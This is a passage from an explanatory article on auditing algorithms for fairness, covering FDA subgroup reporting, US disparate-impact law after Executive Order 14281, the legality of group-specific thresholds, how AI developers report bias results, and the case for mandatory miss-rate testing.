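The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already requires some results by group, under a binding rule for software that alerts doctors to urgent scans. The manufacturer's test data must contain enough cases from important groups of patients to estimate performance in each, with a confidence interval. The rule gives clinical and technical examples of these groups, such as patients with related diseases or images from different equipment, but doesn't name race or sex.

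The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance covers AI devices more broadly and recommends reporting results by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. Such guidance doesn't bind manufacturers. Neither document sets a maximum acceptable gap between groups, so a device that finds 90% of cases in one group and 75% in another could still reach the market if the FDA judged that its benefits outweighed its risks.

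### The United States after Executive Order 14281

The four-fifths rule is based on the legal doctrine of *disparate impact*, under which a practice that disadvantages one group without good reason can be illegal even if nobody intended the harm. The Supreme Court adopted it in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a case about an employer that required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs in which neither predicted success. In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work.

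A worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. If that defence succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity.

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy," which told federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order uses "equality of opportunity" to mean applying the same rules to everyone whatever the results, which differs from Hardt and colleagues' criterion. The EEOC then stopped investigating disparate-impact cases, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. *FTC pares back disparate impact* (Appel, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, followed in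 August 2026. The commission justified the change by arguing that such cases exceed its powers and effectively make companies decide by race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further. Its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) advises the EEOC that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they hold employers liable for unequal effects without regard to likely intent. It argues that an employer needs to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and it treats aptitude tests as presumptively job-related. The OPM, which manages federal hiring, then removed the Guidelines from its own regulations.

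The EEOC plans to withdraw the Guidelines altogether. It aims to issue a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* later reported that the plan had gone to the White House for review.

None of this repeals Title VII, so workers and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact cases. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the vendor Workday over its screening software in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications, HCAMag reports. But employers may soon have less official guidance on how to defend a tool. The administration's position also makes it harder for the EEOC to sue on workers' behalf, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*.

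Auditors could also lose data. In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the reports in which employers count their workers by race and sex. Auditors could never calculate miss rates from those reports, because the reports don't cover rejected applicants. A separate plan would affect audits more, because it would end the duty to keep records that allow analysis of hiring tools by race, sex and ethnicity.

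### Could separate thresholds be illegal?

Hardt and colleagues' method for equalizing miss rates gives each group its own cut-off. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer in the worked example therefore couldn't lower the cut-off for B if A and B were racial groups, even to stop the tool from rejecting half of B's qualified applicants.

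The Office of Legal Counsel's reasoning could also threaten less direct methods. It relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled against New Haven because the city had no strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The Office concludes that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Zafar and colleagues' method, which uses group membership only during training, might fail that test.

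A defender of equal miss rates could reply that the method's purpose is to give equally qualified people the same chance, whatever racial balance results. The opinion is advice to the executive branch, and courts don't have to follow it. Still, a developer who collects better data on group B, or finds a test that identifies B's qualified applicants, faces less legal risk than one who changes B's threshold, because the same rule still applies to everyone. A more accurate tool with less disparity is also the kind of alternative a worker can cite under Title VII.

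Hospitals that take federal money fall under a different law, Title VI. In the Justice Department's view, Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, and the department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI rules in December 2025. On this reading, a hospital may use a model that misses more Black patients as long as the gap is unintentional. Lowering the model's threshold for Black patients to close that gap, however, would be a racial classification, which courts allow only with an exceptionally strong justification.

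Some group-specific thresholds raise this problem less than others. Doctors use different cut-offs for women and men in some blood tests, including the haemoglobin test for anaemia. A platform that sets a separate threshold for each language classifies messages rather than people, although language can be closely linked to national origin.

### What AI developers publish

Developers of general-purpose AI models publish safety results in *system cards*, which they release with new models. The 2025 cards for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both report results on BBQ, a social bias test made up of questions about short scenes. A scene might include an older and a younger person, followed by a question about which of them had trouble using a phone. If the scene doesn't reveal this, the correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the older person is relying on a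 stereotype.

BBQ is a reasonable test for stereotypes in answers, but it contains no harmful messages for a model to catch. On HateCheck, Hy4 missed more abuse aimed at women than at other groups, and a model could do the same even if it answered every BBQ question correctly.

Reports on guard models come closer to measuring equality of opportunity. Meta's 2024 model card for Llama Guard 3 gives F1 and the false-positive rate for each of several languages, but doesn't break results down by the group that a harmful text targets. Readers can't work out the miss rate from these figures unless they also know what share of the test cases was harmful. With an F1 of 0.87 and a false-positive rate of 5%, the miss rate is 19% if half of the test cases are harmful and 14% if 30% are. Meta would already have the counts needed to report the miss rate.

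Outside researchers, including Sabadin et al. and Khan et al., have filled some of this gap by running their own tests in several languages. They could do this because anyone can download these models, but a company that runs its own classifier privately can keep outsiders from repeating the test.

### Should a miss-rate test be mandatory?

One argument for a mandatory test is that the tool that rejects half of B's qualified applicants still passes the four-fifths rule. Checking selection rates alone won't reveal the problem, and rejected applicants can't find it because each sees only one decision. Developers and employers could look for it, but few rules require them to. "Everything feels quite voluntary right now," Bana told HCAMag. The FDA's rule for urgent scans suggests that regulators can require results for each group without requiring those results to be equal, which would also avoid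 much of the legal trouble over separate thresholds.

One objection is that developers will improve the required number instead of the model. They can equalize miss rates by missing more cases in the group the model serves better, or by flagging many more people in the other group. They can also change who counts as a positive case. Suppose the employer in the example decides that 20 of the qualified applicants whom the tool rejected in B were not qualified after all, because their careers were unusual. The tool still selects 25 qualified people from B, but the total is now 30 instead of 50, so B's miss rate falls from 50% to 17%.

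Reporting false alarms as well would expose some of these tactics, but not the last one. Exposing that one requires someone other than the developer to define a positive case, or at least to check the definition. Ragnedda and Ruiu similarly argue that a provider shouldn't be able to choose the benchmark and the evidence without outside scrutiny.

A mandatory test also needs sensitive data. About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had not reported their race, and some people have good reason not to give it to an employer or a platform. Auditors can reduce the intrusion by asking only a sample of people. But if testing is voluntary, a company can avoid finding a racial gap by never asking about race. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their own findings may discourage other vendors from collecting demographic data or sharing it with researchers. If the law required testing, companies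 would no longer gain by not collecting the data.

Ragnedda and Ruiu raise a more basic objection, to what they call "bias laundering." An institution makes a political choice about what a system should predict, and a successful audit then makes that choice look like a neutral technical fact. A system with equal error rates can still serve a punitive welfare policy or a form of surveillance that should not exist. They consider technical audits indispensable, but want every important audit to also establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision.

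The main example is the tool that predicted medical costs instead of illness. An auditor who accepted cost as the target could have found equal miss rates for Black and White patients, and the hospital could have published that result as evidence of fairness.
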